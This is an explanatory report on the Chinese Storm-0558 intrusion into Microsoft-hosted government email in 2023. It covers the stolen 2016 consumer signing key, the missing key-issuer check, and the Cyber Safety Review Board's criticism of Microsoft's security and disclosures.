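# Microsoft's disclosures of state intrusions in 2023 and 2024 and the Cyber Safety Review Board's critique

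## Login tokens, signing keys and the Cyber Safety Review Board

As a cloud provider, Microsoft runs computing, storage and email in its own data centers for other organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. In July 2023 it disclosed that hackers based in China, whom it calls Storm-0558, had been reading customers' email. In January 2024 it disclosed that a Russian intelligence service, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had been reading the email of Microsoft employees. Both cases were state intrusions, meaning break-ins that investigators attribute to a government or to hackers working for one. The Cyber Safety Review Board (the Board), a panel of US officials and private experts that worked from 2022 until its dismissal in January 2025, examined the first intrusion. It criticized Microsoft's security and the company's public statements about the theft of a cryptographic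 key.

### How a mail service checks a login

When someone logs in to a work mailbox in a browser, the password goes to an identity provider, a system that is separate from the mail service and handles logins for many applications. If the password is correct, and the second factor too where the employer requires one, the identity provider issues an authentication token, a short piece of data that identifies the user and what the user may open. The browser then presents the token to the mail service.

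Anyone could write such a pass, so the identity provider signs it. *Security tokens*, a page in Microsoft's developer documentation, describes how this works with two mathematically linked keys. The provider keeps one key, the signing key, private and publishes the other. It uses the signing key to compute a signature over the token's contents, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature came from the signing key. The public key can't make signatures, so it is safe to publish. The mail service therefore needs no secret of its own and can check a token without contacting the identity provider at each login.

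A good signature is not enough, though. Microsoft tells outside developers to make several checks, and its own mail service needs them just as much:

1. Read the identifier of the signing key in the token's header and find the matching public key in the list that the identity provider publishes.
2. Verify the signature with that public key. If someone has altered the token since the provider signed it, the signature no longer fits.
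3. Check the audience, which is the application that the token is for. A token for a calendar application should not open a mailbox.
4. Check the issuer, the authority that the token names as its source. For a work account this is the directory of one particular organization.
5. Check that the key from step 1 may sign for that issuer.

The last step in checking a login token is to compare the key that signed it with the issuer it names. This step is the easiest to forget, because by then everything looks genuine. Microsoft publishes one list of public keys for both personal and organizational accounts, and the list names the issuer that may use each key. Keys for personal accounts carry one fixed identifier, and a service should accept them only when the token names exactly that issuer. Keys for organizations carry a template, into which the service inserts the organization's identifier.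 If someone signs a token for a diplomat's work mailbox with a key for personal accounts, the signature verifies, and only the comparison of key and issuer exposes the mismatch. In 2023 Storm-0558 got into government mailboxes through a mail system whose developers had left out that comparison, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023).

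### Two kinds of account

Microsoft has separate keys for personal and work accounts partly for historical reasons. It designed its consumer login system more than 20 years ago and later added the enterprise one, Azure Active Directory (now Entra). The two kinds of account are also managed by different people, as Sonia Cuff (2021) explained to administrators in *What's the difference between a personal Microsoft account and a work or school account?* A personal account opens Outlook.com, Skype or Xbox Live, and Microsoft alone manages the settings, in one worldwide pool where each username can exist only once. A work account belongs to the employer, who creates it, resets its password, can require a second factor and can watch for suspicious logins.

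The consumer and enterprise account systems do not synchronize user information, and a person who tries a personal account on a business service gets an error message. Microsoft (2023) wrote in its first post about the intrusion that it issues and manages consumer and enterprise keys from separate systems, and that each key should be valid only for its own system. Under that design, a thief with a consumer key could do a lot of damage to holders of personal accounts but none to a government department.

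### Why a stolen key is worse than a stolen password

A stolen signing key gives a thief access to every account whose tokens it can sign, whereas a stolen password opens only one account, and a second factor or a password change may stop the thief. With the key, the thief can forge a token in any user's name. The service doesn't ask for a password or second factor, because the token is evidence that the user has already logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) calls such keys the "cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels."

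Short token lifetimes give little protection against a stolen signing key. Microsoft's access tokens usually expire after 60 to 90 minutes by default, which limits what a thief can do with a single stolen token, but a forger who holds the key can sign a new one whenever the last expires. Rotating signing keys, or replacing them regularly, helps because a stolen key stops working once services no longer trust it. A provider can also record every token it issues and refuse any that is missing from the record, even if its signature is valid. The Board recommended both measures, and noted that the second does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

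Customers can do almost nothing about forged login tokens. Changing a password does not invalidate the tokens, and only the provider can revoke the signing key. In 2023 only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, so customers also depended on the company to tell them they had been breached.

### Who hears of a breach, and how

A cloud provider that has suffered a breach has four audiences, and it normally reaches each by a different route:

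- Affected customers hear from the provider directly, organizations through their administrators and individuals by email, text message or an alert in an app.
- The government hears through contacts with the FBI and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps to defend federal networks.
- Investors hear through a Form 8-K, a public filing whose Item 1.05 covers cybersecurity incidents that are material, that is, important enough that a reasonable investor would probably weigh them in a decision.
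- The public hears through the company's blog posts, and through the journalists and security researchers who read them.

Each of these routes is less dependable than it appears. According to the FBI's account to the Board, some victims in 2023 mistook Microsoft's direct notices for spam and ignored them. The FBI then arranged to notify every account owner it had identified. Law and contracts limited what Microsoft could tell the government about victims who had not consented. The blog posts were available to everyone, but Microsoft chose their content and timing.

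Yet customers rely on these posts to judge their own risk, decide what to spend on security and work out what to tell their clients and regulators. The Board thought customers could reasonably expect a provider to update its account as the investigation progresses and to correct any errors.

### The Board and its members

President Joe Biden ordered the Board's creation on May 12, 2021, after the hack of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and other large intrusions. The White House's *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) describes the Board's purpose as analyzing significant incidents and making concrete recommendations. The full text of the executive order, in the Federal Register (2021), reserved seats for the Defense and Justice Departments, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI, and for representatives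 of private cybersecurity or software suppliers. It also required that either the chair or the deputy chair come from government and the other from the private sector.

CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* dates the Board's establishment to September 2021, but the Department of Homeland Security didn't name the first members until February 2022, and some of the Board's supporters complained about the delay. The Board had 15 members, according to PBS's *Homeland Security creates new cyber safety board to review hacks*, and one of them came from Microsoft. Robert Silvers, a senior official of the department, was chair and Heather Adkins of Google was his deputy.

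A board that draws its experts from the industry it reviews will run into conflicts of interest. Under the rules in CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), private members were special government employees who served in a personal capacity and had to disclose their finances. Members with a potential conflict, such as a review involving the products of their employer or its competitor, had to be recused. Before the Microsoft review, the department recused four members, which left eight officials and four people from outside government. Dmitri Alperovitch, the chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, served as deputy chair for that review.

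### How a case reached the Board

The Board could not choose its own cases. The president, the secretary of homeland security and, from October 2021, the director of CISA could assign them. The secretary also had to convene the Board after any incident serious enough for the government to set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that coordinates several agencies' response. For other incidents, the decision was discretionary, and the factors CISA listed included the incident's severity, the weaknesses it exposed beyond the victim, and the chance of learning something not already published. A commentary in Lawfare called the order's guidance on choosing cases insufficient because it offered only the phrase "significant cyber incident" and a reference to definitions elsewhere.

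The first case shows how much discretion this left. Biden's order told the Board to begin with the SolarWinds campaign, but the White House and the department chose Log4j, widely used open-source software in which researchers had found a severe flaw in late 2021. The flaw let attackers take control of machines over the internet, ranging from industrial control systems to consumer electronics.

The Log4j review ran from February to July 2022 and took nearly 136 days, though the order had allowed 90. The second review, which CISA announced in December 2022, concerned Lapsus$, a hacker group that broke into large organizations to extort money. CISA assigned the Microsoft review in August 2023. It was the first to center on one company's conduct, although the Board also had instructions to look at the security of cloud logins across the industry.

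### What a review could do to a company

The Board had no subpoena power, so it could not compel people to testify or hand over documents. It asked for interviews and written answers, and companies could refuse. Nextgov's *DHS Official to Chair Biden-ordered Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) reported that cybersecurity professionals were already saying the Board needed subpoena power when its first members took their seats.

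The Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) reported that more than 80 companies had responded to its Log4j review but that some organizations had declined to cooperate fully or at all. It called this an "easy" case for cooperation, because the flaw affected thousands of organizations and few of them faced an investigation or regulatory scrutiny over it. A company at the center of its own incident might have good reason to withhold information. The Board therefore asked Congress for a limited subpoena power, which it expected to use rarely, and compared its need for data with that of investigators at the scene of an air crash.

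The Biden administration backed the request. The obvious objection was that some of the investigators worked full time for private firms. The Washington Times (2024) reported in January 2024 that many questions remained about how much authority to give them. The administration's proposal partly addressed this objection by letting only the federal members vote on a subpoena. The Board conducted the whole Microsoft review without a subpoena.

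The executive order also gave the Board no power to fine a company, order it to change a product or decide who owed damages. The Board's recommendations went to the secretary, who passed them to the president. Other people had to act on them, and sometimes did. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, adopted rules against SIM swapping, a fraud in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number. Its chairwoman said the commission was following the Board's Lapsus$ recommendation.

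Follow-up on recommendations was weak. The Board's charter provided for five full-time staff, but in October 2022 its members reported that they had been filling staffing gaps on their own time. The Lawfare commentary described the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, as a better model because its staff track recommendations between accidents.

The Board could publish its findings and name the company. It could also question rival firms about their practices, receive intelligence briefings and compare all this with Microsoft's own account. A critical report from a panel of senior security officials is damaging to a provider that sells to governments, which probably gave Microsoft a reason to cooperate without a subpoena. The Board thanked the company for its full cooperation. However, much of what the Board learned about events inside Microsoft came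 from the company's own briefings and written answers, and the Board could not force it to hand over documents.

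## May to June 2023: how Storm-0558 read government email

By May 15, 2023 at the latest, Storm-0558 was reading mail in Exchange Online, the email service that Microsoft hosts for organizations. The group logged in with authentication tokens it had forged using a consumer signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. This worked on government mailboxes only because of two separate failures at Microsoft: its services still accepted a seven-year-old key, and Exchange Online accepted a key meant for personal accounts.

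### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it delayed because of unforeseen difficulties in hardening the systems that handle consumer keys. The cloud security company Wiz decoded the key's public certificate for *Compromised Microsoft Key* and found that it had expired on April 4, 2021. But the key was still on Microsoft's public list of trusted keys in late June 2023.

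Microsoft had automated the rotation of its enterprise keys and planned to do the same for consumer keys, but in 2023 it still hadn't. Staff rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until the manual process caused a major cloud outage in 2021. Microsoft then stopped rotating them altogether.

Microsoft suspended the procedure after it caused an outage and did not resume it before the intrusion. The company had no replacement for it and no automatic alert for signing keys that had grown too old.

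Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) describes the stolen key as "inactive." It was inactive only in the sense that Microsoft's login system should no longer have been signing tokens with it. Services still accepted tokens signed with the key.

### The check that the mail developers left out

The second failure began in September 2018, when Microsoft started publishing the public keys for personal and work accounts at one shared address. Customers had wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. An application that used the shared list had to check for itself which keys were valid for which kind of account, and Microsoft updated its documentation to explain this.

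Microsoft did not update the code to match. Its library for developers had a function that verified a token's signature but did not compare the key with the issuer. In 2022 the mail system moved to the shared list. Microsoft wrote in its blog post of September 6, 2023 (the September post) that the mail system's developers assumed the library did both checks, so they never added the comparison.

Microsoft later corrected what the September post said about the theft of the key, but it did not change this explanation of the mail flaw. The Board gives much the same explanation and adds that Microsoft used a variety of libraries to verify tokens in different systems, which made consistent checking harder and the repair slower. The Board learned about the flaw mainly from Microsoft's briefings, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

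If Microsoft had retired the 2016 key on schedule, it would have been gone about a year before the mail system started to trust consumer keys. But a thief with a newer consumer key could still have used the flaw.

Microsoft does not know when Storm-0558 discovered that a consumer key would open work mailboxes, but guesses that the group did so by trial and error. It also believes that the group was studying Microsoft's technology during the campaign and had bypassed security measures in test tenants, cloud environments set up for experiments.

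### One forged token, step by step

Suppose that an invented diplomat has a work mailbox in Exchange Online and that Storm-0558 wants to read it. The forgery would go roughly like this:

1. The hackers write a token that names the diplomat as the user, the browser version of Outlook as the audience and the State Department's directory as the issuer. They sign it with the 2016 key and put that key's identifier in the header.
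2. The mail system looks up the identifier in the shared list and finds the matching public key.
3. It verifies the signature. The result is good, because the hackers signed with a real Microsoft key.
4. If it looks at the audience and the issuer separately, both are acceptable, since the hackers could write whatever the mail system expected to see.
5. It should now compare the key with the issuer. The shared list ties the 2016 key to the one fixed issuer for personal accounts, but the token names the State Department. **The mail system should refuse the token at this point.** Its code does not make the comparison, so it lets the hackers in.

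Once inside, the hackers asked an interface in Outlook for an access token to Exchange Online. Microsoft found that a further flaw let anyone who presented an old token to this interface get a new one, so the hackers could keep renewing their access. They then used scripts to download messages, attachments and whole conversations.

Storm-0558 routed this traffic through proxy servers, some of them close to the victims, probably to make it blend in with ordinary use. Its members worked mainly from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. China time, Monday to Friday. In July 2023, Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was based in China.

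### How the State Department noticed

On June 15, 2023, the State Department's security operations center detected anomalies in access to the department's mail. The next day, an analyst there saw several alerts from a rule the center had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi."

The rule used a log named MailItemsAccessed, which records each time someone opens items in a mailbox and which application they use. Analysts could use the log to spot an unusual program opening mail, though not to tell that a token was forged. The department's analysts, who had three years of experience with odd mailbox access, had listed the applications that normally accessed its mailboxes and set the rule to flag any others. In June 2023 the rule flagged an application identifier that did not normally access mail there, according to CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook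 Online* (2023).

The rule that triggered the warning had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal. The center rated it a moderate event. Its staff investigated anyway, contacted Microsoft on Friday, June 16, and worked through a holiday weekend with the company's help.

By June 19 they had found that hackers had entered six accounts, including those of people supporting Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. The Board lists six more accounts for June 21 to 24. The department found another account by analyzing a server the hackers had used. The government had obtained a copy of a server's disk on June 21 by serving legal papers on the US company that hosted it.

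CISA later tried to recreate the intrusion. It couldn't forge a token without the 2016 key, but it could imitate how the hackers had extracted the mail. It concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. CISA and the FBI knew of no other audit log that would have revealed the activity.

### A log that most victims had not bought

The State Department had the MailItemsAccessed log because it paid for G5, Microsoft's premium license for government agencies. Few, if any, of the other victims had a license that included the log.

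Microsoft could switch on better logging for a victim after the intrusion was discovered, but the new log started only from that moment, so it could not show what the hackers had already done. For example, Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the intrusion on June 23. It initially reported that the hackers had taken data on June 21, but logs it supplied later showed that they had first got in on June 6.

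Commerce could not check either date itself. It asked for the internal logs behind some of Microsoft's information, but Microsoft shared only parts of Commerce's audit logs and some internet addresses to search for. The Board found that the incomplete data kept the department from fully assessing the damage. The British victims lacked the premium logs too, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

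CIO Dive reported that US lawmakers publicly rebuked Microsoft for charging extra for security logs, and that in July 2023 the company decided to offer enhanced logging for free.

Free logs would probably not have exposed Storm-0558 much sooner at most of the other victims. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed the MailItemsAccessed log in detail, because it is so large, and that smaller ones would struggle to analyze it at all. The State Department had paid for the log and also put years of work into using it. The better argument for free logging is that, after a warning, even an organization that has never opened its logs can search them or give them to an investigator.

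### Ten days to recognize a forgery

Microsoft needed ten days to work out how the hackers were getting in. At first its investigators assumed ordinary token theft, in which malware on the victims' devices copied genuine tokens. The NCSC suspected the same thing on Microsoft's initial advice, and spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, especially Apple ones.

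Over the following days Microsoft's analysts noticed that the credentials used in Exchange Online did not match any tokens in the login system's records. This suggested that Microsoft had not issued the tokens, and the analysts suspected that someone was forging them with a stolen enterprise key. On June 26 they discovered that the key was the 2016 consumer key, which should not have worked on those mailboxes.

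Microsoft staff worked through the night, and by the end of June 27 the company was highly confident that the hackers were forging tokens with a stolen key. It rated the incident SEV-0, its highest severity level, which brings in senior leadership and the company's directors.

Microsoft found it harder to establish how the key had been stolen. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it and that an adversary had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. Microsoft assigned a team to each hypothesis to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect another such theft. The work was still going on when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

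The published dates for shutting the hackers out are inconsistent. According to the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on June 24 but realized only "on or about June 26" that the hackers were using it.

For the June 24 date the Board cites Microsoft's technical post of July 14, 2023 and an anonymous source. But the post has no entry for June 24. Microsoft lists these steps instead:

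| Date in 2023 | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Stopped Outlook from renewing tokens in the way that the hackers had exploited |
| June 27 | Blocked tokens signed with the 2016 key in the browser version of Outlook, which ended the access to work mail |
| June 29 | Finished replacing the key |
| July 3 | Blocked the key for all affected personal accounts, so that tokens already issued would stop working |

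Microsoft's dates are more plausible. They put the repair after the discovery, and they fit the evidence from Wiz, which found that the old key was replaced in the public list between June 27 and July 5. Microsoft may have taken some precaution on June 24 that its post leaves out, but the Board doesn't describe one. The Board's date implies that the hackers lost their access on June 24. If Microsoft's dates are right, they could have kept reading victims' work mail until June 27, and tokens they had already forged may have opened personal mailboxes until July 3.

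### What the hackers took

Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts around the world. The organizations included the State and Commerce Departments, the House of Representatives and three think tanks. Outside the United States, the victims included four government bodies, three private companies or similar organizations, and four educational institutions. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the US, and some belonged to former government officials.

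The best-known victims all dealt with China in some way:

- Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce
- Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China
- Daniel Kritenbrink, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, who traveled to China with Blinken in June
- Don Bacon, a Republican congressman who sits on the House Armed Services Committee and belongs to the Taiwan caucus

The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, told reporters that none of them was classified, according to *US State Department says 60,000 emails taken in alleged Chinese hack* (2023).

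Unclassified mail can still be useful to a foreign government. In *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from senior State Department officials in May*, CNN's Lyngaas reported a Senate staffer's account of a Senate briefing on the thefts. The stolen messages included officials' travel itineraries. The hackers also got a list of every email address in the department, which would help anyone planning another attack on it.

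The staffer said the emails came from ten accounts, nine of which belonged to officials working on East Asia and the Pacific. The Board's figures for the department add up to 13 accounts. The Board interviewed the department directly and reported about six months later, so its figure is probably more complete.

Microsoft had an unusually good way to count victims. None of its own systems signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so investigators could search the logs for requests with that combination and know they came from the hackers. Microsoft published May 15 as the start of the intrusion, but it normally kept such logs for 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. The totals are therefore reliable for the weeks the logs covered, but could be too low if the hackers started before then.

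With the 2016 key and the mail flaw, the hackers could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft believes they held back on purpose, weighing the information they wanted against the risk of detection. The Board thought they also prioritized valuable and time-sensitive targets, and the timing of the intrusion, just before Blinken's visit to Beijing, supports this. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

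### The engineer from Affirmed Networks

Storm-0558 had been in Microsoft's network before. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G and other advanced networking. Microsoft believes that the hackers had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device because of the engineer's expertise. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the engineer connected the compromised device to Microsoft's network.

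The hackers captured an authentication token from this engineer and replayed it, presenting it as their own, which gave them access to Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. They went through documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, and the Board reported that they were looking for information about how Microsoft manages its cloud and its login systems.

Storm-0558's interest in logins predated the 2023 intrusion. Google linked at least one entity connected with Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Google also linked that entity to the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, whose SecurID devices generate login codes.

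Microsoft thinks the 2021 intrusion probably led to the theft of the 2016 key. The circumstances fit, since the hackers wanted login secrets, had months inside the network, and, Microsoft believes, reached sensitive authentication data. But Microsoft's main reason is that it knows of no other time Storm-0558 entered its network. That argument is weak because a company that failed to notice one intruder for months could have missed another.

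Microsoft has no direct evidence of how Storm-0558 obtained the key. It has no log of anyone copying the key, and it has not found the key anywhere the engineer's account could reach. In September 2023 it suggested that a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when it fails, had carried the key to such a place, but it later acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It also looked for a malicious insider, found no sign of one and considers that explanation unlikely.

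The timing does not settle the matter either. If Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, about two years passed before its first known use against Exchange Online. The mail flaw dates only from 2022, which could explain part of that delay, but there would be no delay if the key was stolen in 2022 or 2023. Still, by late September 2023 Lyngaas had reported, citing Microsoft, that the campaign began with the breach of a Microsoft engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft was still scanning its network for copies of the key.

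## July 2023: Microsoft's first public statements and the gaps others found

Microsoft first told the public about the intrusion on July 11, 2023. That was 25 days after the State Department's call and two weeks after the company became highly confident that hackers were forging tokens with a stolen key. It published two posts that day, a technical notice and a shorter statement for general readers, and followed them on July 14 with a long technical analysis.

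### What Microsoft published

In the technical notice, Microsoft reported that since May 15 Storm-0558 had been reading mail from about 25 organizations and from the personal accounts of people probably connected with them. It attributed the access to a consumer signing key the hackers had "acquired" and a "token validation issue" that let the key open work mail. It had seen the hackers use forged tokens only in the browser version of Outlook and in Outlook.com. Microsoft wrote that it had blocked the attack, that customers did not need to do anything, and that its investigations indicated no impact on anyone it had not contacted.

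The estimate of 25 organizations was close to the final count of 22. Microsoft's *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity* (2023), the statement for general readers, mentioned only "a small number" of personal accounts, and the final count was 503. Microsoft had given the FBI a list of affected accounts on July 10, so it could probably have published a figure.

The July 14 analysis was much more useful to defenders. Microsoft (2023) explained the forgery, dated each repair and listed nearly 40 internet addresses the hackers had used. It also published the stolen key's thumbprint, a short code that identifies the key's certificate, which let outsiders look for the key in Microsoft's public lists.

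In none of the three posts did Microsoft reveal how old the key was. Wiz published its dates a week later.

### A root cause, but no explanation of the theft

Near the top of the July 14 analysis, Microsoft wrote that it had "identified the root cause." A root cause is the failure that let an intrusion happen and that a company must fix to prevent another. Further down, Microsoft wrote that it was still investigating how the hackers had acquired the key.

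These two statements are compatible only if the validation error was the whole root cause. The error explains how the hackers could use a consumer key to open government mailboxes, but they needed the key to forge any token, and Microsoft did not know how they had got it. Anyone who read only the summary could easily have concluded that Microsoft understood the entire intrusion.

Microsoft said it had invalidated all the consumer signing keys then in use, moved the new ones to the better-protected store it used for enterprise keys, and isolated the systems that issued them. It also said Storm-0558 had switched to other techniques once the stolen key stopped working, which is good evidence that the hackers had no second working key.

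Microsoft also wrote that its improvements disrupted the methods it believed the hackers could have used to get the key. This assurance was weaker than the other because Microsoft had not established which method they had used, so it could not be sure it had blocked the right one.

### Issue, error and flaw

Microsoft did not call the validation error a vulnerability in any of the three posts. It called the error a "token validation issue" on July 11 and "a validation error in Microsoft code" on July 14. It called the separate problem with token renewal a "design flaw." The word "vulnerabilities" appears once, in the July 14 analysis, referring to weaknesses in other applications that Storm-0558 had exploited.

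The choice of word matters because software companies normally register vulnerabilities in a public catalog, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which customers use to track weaknesses in their suppliers' products. Cloud providers don't always register a flaw they can fix without customers having to do anything. The Board later criticized this practice because it makes the risks of relying on a cloud provider harder to understand.

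Microsoft may have been following that custom, and "a validation error in Microsoft code" is a plain enough admission of fault. Others used stronger terms. Ducklin wrote of "two semi-zero days" in *Microsoft hit by Storm season*, on the website of the security company Sophos. The phrase plays on "zero-day," a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. When The Stack, a technology news site, asked what the "token validation issue" was, Microsoft replied that it had nothing to add to its blog post. It did not explain until September why its developers had left out the check.

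### Wiz and the reach of the key

On July 21 Wiz argued that the stolen key could have given access to far more than Outlook. Its researchers had found the key by its thumbprint in archived copies of Microsoft's public lists of keys. Microsoft publishes separate lists for different types of application, and each application checks tokens against one of them. The stolen key was on the list for personal accounts and on the shared list for applications that accept both personal and work accounts. Any application that relied on either list, whether built by Microsoft or a customer, would have accepted the key's signature.

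Wiz found that the risk depended on which accounts an application accepted:

| Accounts the application accepts | What a forger with the key could do |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Log in as any user |
| Personal and work accounts | Log in as any personal user, and as a work user if the developers had not compared the key with the issuer |
| Work accounts from many organizations | Log in only if the developers had used the shared list by mistake |
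| Work accounts from one organization | Nothing |

These findings applied only to applications that used version 2.0 of Microsoft's login system. Those applications included SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams where those services accepted personal accounts, and customers' own websites with a "Login with Microsoft" button.

Work accounts were at risk because of the same missing check that had exposed government mail. Wiz suspected that many other applications also lacked the check, which Microsoft added to its developer library only on July 12. Microsoft told customers they could install the new library at their next security maintenance, while Wiz listed the update first among its recommended actions.

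Revoking the key stopped new forgeries, but Wiz saw two ways hackers might have kept their access. They could have used an earlier forged login to create a separate access key or a back door inside an application. An application that had saved an old copy of Microsoft's list of trusted keys might also still accept the stolen key.

Customers would have struggled to find out whether any of this had happened. The hackers could make tokens on their own machines, which left no record of a login in Microsoft's cloud portal, and most applications did not log which key had signed a token.

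A Microsoft spokesperson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that many of the claims in Wiz's analysis were "speculative and not evidence-based." In a later statement to CyberScoop, Microsoft called them "hypothetical attack scenarios" and said it had not observed such outcomes. But CyberScoop noted that Microsoft's engineers had vetted the analysis, and Wiz had thanked the company for helping to make it technically accurate.

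Microsoft's reply did not really address Wiz's claim, which was only that the key could have opened other applications. Microsoft had observed no misuse, which is good evidence about its own services because it could search their logs for consumer keys used on work accounts. It is much weaker evidence about applications that customers ran themselves, because those could check a token without contacting Microsoft, and the company might never have seen a forgery.

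The Board later agreed with Wiz about what the key could do. It wrote that the hackers could have entered other Microsoft and third-party applications, including some that accepted consumer accounts by design and others that trusted the key by mistake. It cited a meeting with Microsoft as one of its sources. But it also reported that Microsoft was confident the hackers had entered only Exchange Online, and it offered no evidence to the contrary.

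According to the Board, CISA also reviewed Microsoft's public statements and found them unclear about the scope and impact of the theft. CISA found gaps in what they said about what else the key allowed the hackers to do, how Microsoft had responded, and whether the hackers could have reached internal servers or more keys. Microsoft had written on July 11 that it had no indication that the hackers had used any other key, but this left open whether they had taken others, which was still unresolved when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

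### Senator Wyden's letter

On July 27 Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, asked three federal agencies to hold Microsoft responsible for "negligent cybersecurity practices." Wyden (2023) built part of his case on Microsoft's own posts, in which the company said it had moved its consumer keys to a "hardened key store." He asked whether the stolen key had been kept outside a hardware security module, a device designed to keep anyone from copying the keys inside it. After the SolarWinds hack, Microsoft had faulted customers for not keeping their keys in such devices.

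He also said that a single key should not have opened so many customers' mail, and that Microsoft's services should not have accepted a key that expired in 2021. He asked why neither Microsoft's own audits nor outside ones had caught these failures.

The SolarWinds campaign was central to the letter. Russian hackers had stolen signing keys from organizations that ran Microsoft's login software on their own servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told a Senate committee that those who wanted the best security should move to the cloud. In the intrusion disclosed in July 2023, hackers had obtained a signing key that belonged to Microsoft, the cloud provider.

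Wyden made a different request of each agency:

- **CISA** should have the Board investigate the intrusion, including how Microsoft had stored the key and why its audits had failed.
- **The Justice Department** should examine whether Microsoft had broken federal law, given the department's promise to pursue government contractors with poor security.
- **The Federal Trade Commission** should look for unfair or deceptive practices and for violations of a 20-year consent decree, which had required Microsoft to protect users of Passport, its older login system, and of similar services.

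The consent decree expired in December 2022, before the known mail thefts. But Microsoft had stopped rotating its consumer keys in 2021, while the decree was in force. If the decree covered the newer login system, that decision might have violated it.

Wyden also blamed the government for never having the Board review the SolarWinds hack, although Biden had ordered it to. He thought a review would quite likely have exposed Microsoft's poor handling of keys and might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. This is speculative, since the SolarWinds hackers had stolen keys from customers' servers, and a review might not have covered Microsoft's consumer keys.

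Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the Board's review on August 11. The Board eventually recommended storing keys in isolated systems, with hardware modules where feasible, but its report does not establish whether the 2016 key had been stored in such a module. Senator Ron Wyden's office later complained in *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft* that Microsoft's security record had not affected its federal contracts.

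### The decision to widen free logging

Microsoft had already given way on one complaint, that it charged extra for logs. None of its three posts mentioned the log that the State Department had used to discover the intrusion, or its extra charge. CISA and the FBI named the log, MailItemsAccessed, in their advisory of July 12. Within days, SC Media, a security trade publication, was covering the charge for logs under the heading "Pay to play" security.

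On July 19, eight days after the first posts, Microsoft announced that it would give customers wider access to security logs at no extra cost. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* presented the change as a response to growing threats from states and the result of work with customers and CISA. In CISA's press release, its director, Jen Easterly, welcomed the decision as a step in the right direction but acknowledged that it would take time to carry out. CISA later announced that federal agencies were getting the expanded logs, including one that had exposed Storm-0558.

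### How victims learned of the intrusion

Microsoft began notifying organizations around June 19 and individuals around July 4. It told the Commerce Department on June 23, but at first gave a date for the intrusion that was too late. According to the Board, Microsoft then named Commerce as a victim in its July 11 post without warning the department.

The Board may be wrong about where Commerce's name appeared. The current version of neither July 11 post names the department, and the technical notice's revision history lists no deletion of a name. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that the State and Commerce Departments had themselves acknowledged being affected. Microsoft may have named Commerce in some other statement. The complaint about the lack of a warning is more credible because the Board's source was the department, which would know whether it had received one.

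In Britain, Microsoft first reported three affected accounts to the NCSC and later found more victims. Between July 4 and July 14 it sent notices to 63 prominent people there. Some may therefore have received theirs after July 11, when Microsoft suggested that anyone it had not contacted was unaffected. The NCSC feared that victims would overlook the notices, so it briefed the most sensitive victims itself.

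Congressman Don Bacon's experience shows why notices failed. The first message he noticed from Microsoft was an email prompting him to change his password. He thought it looked strange and possibly fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly.

About a month later, the FBI told Bacon that hackers had got into his personal email because of a compromise at Microsoft, not because of anything he had done. The only protective step Microsoft had recommended was changing his password, which could not have stopped a forged token. Microsoft sent him a fuller explanation at some point after its first email.

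Microsoft had a legitimate reason for some of the delay, because it could not freely name victims to the government. For example, when the hackers entered government employees' personal accounts, Microsoft at first could not give the employees' names to their agencies. It suggested that the government obtain a warrant, and the agencies had to wait before they could help their staff. Such limits protect customers' privacy, but Microsoft could still have sent the victims a clearer message.

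### Why Microsoft delayed contact with CISA

Microsoft also delayed contacting CISA. The Board reported that the company did not know the root cause for some time and was reluctant to share data until it was more certain. CISA eventually contacted Microsoft about its own attempt to recreate the intrusion, and Microsoft confirmed that it had seen the test on its systems. Microsoft then gave CISA detailed briefings and limited access to its evidence about the hackers' servers.

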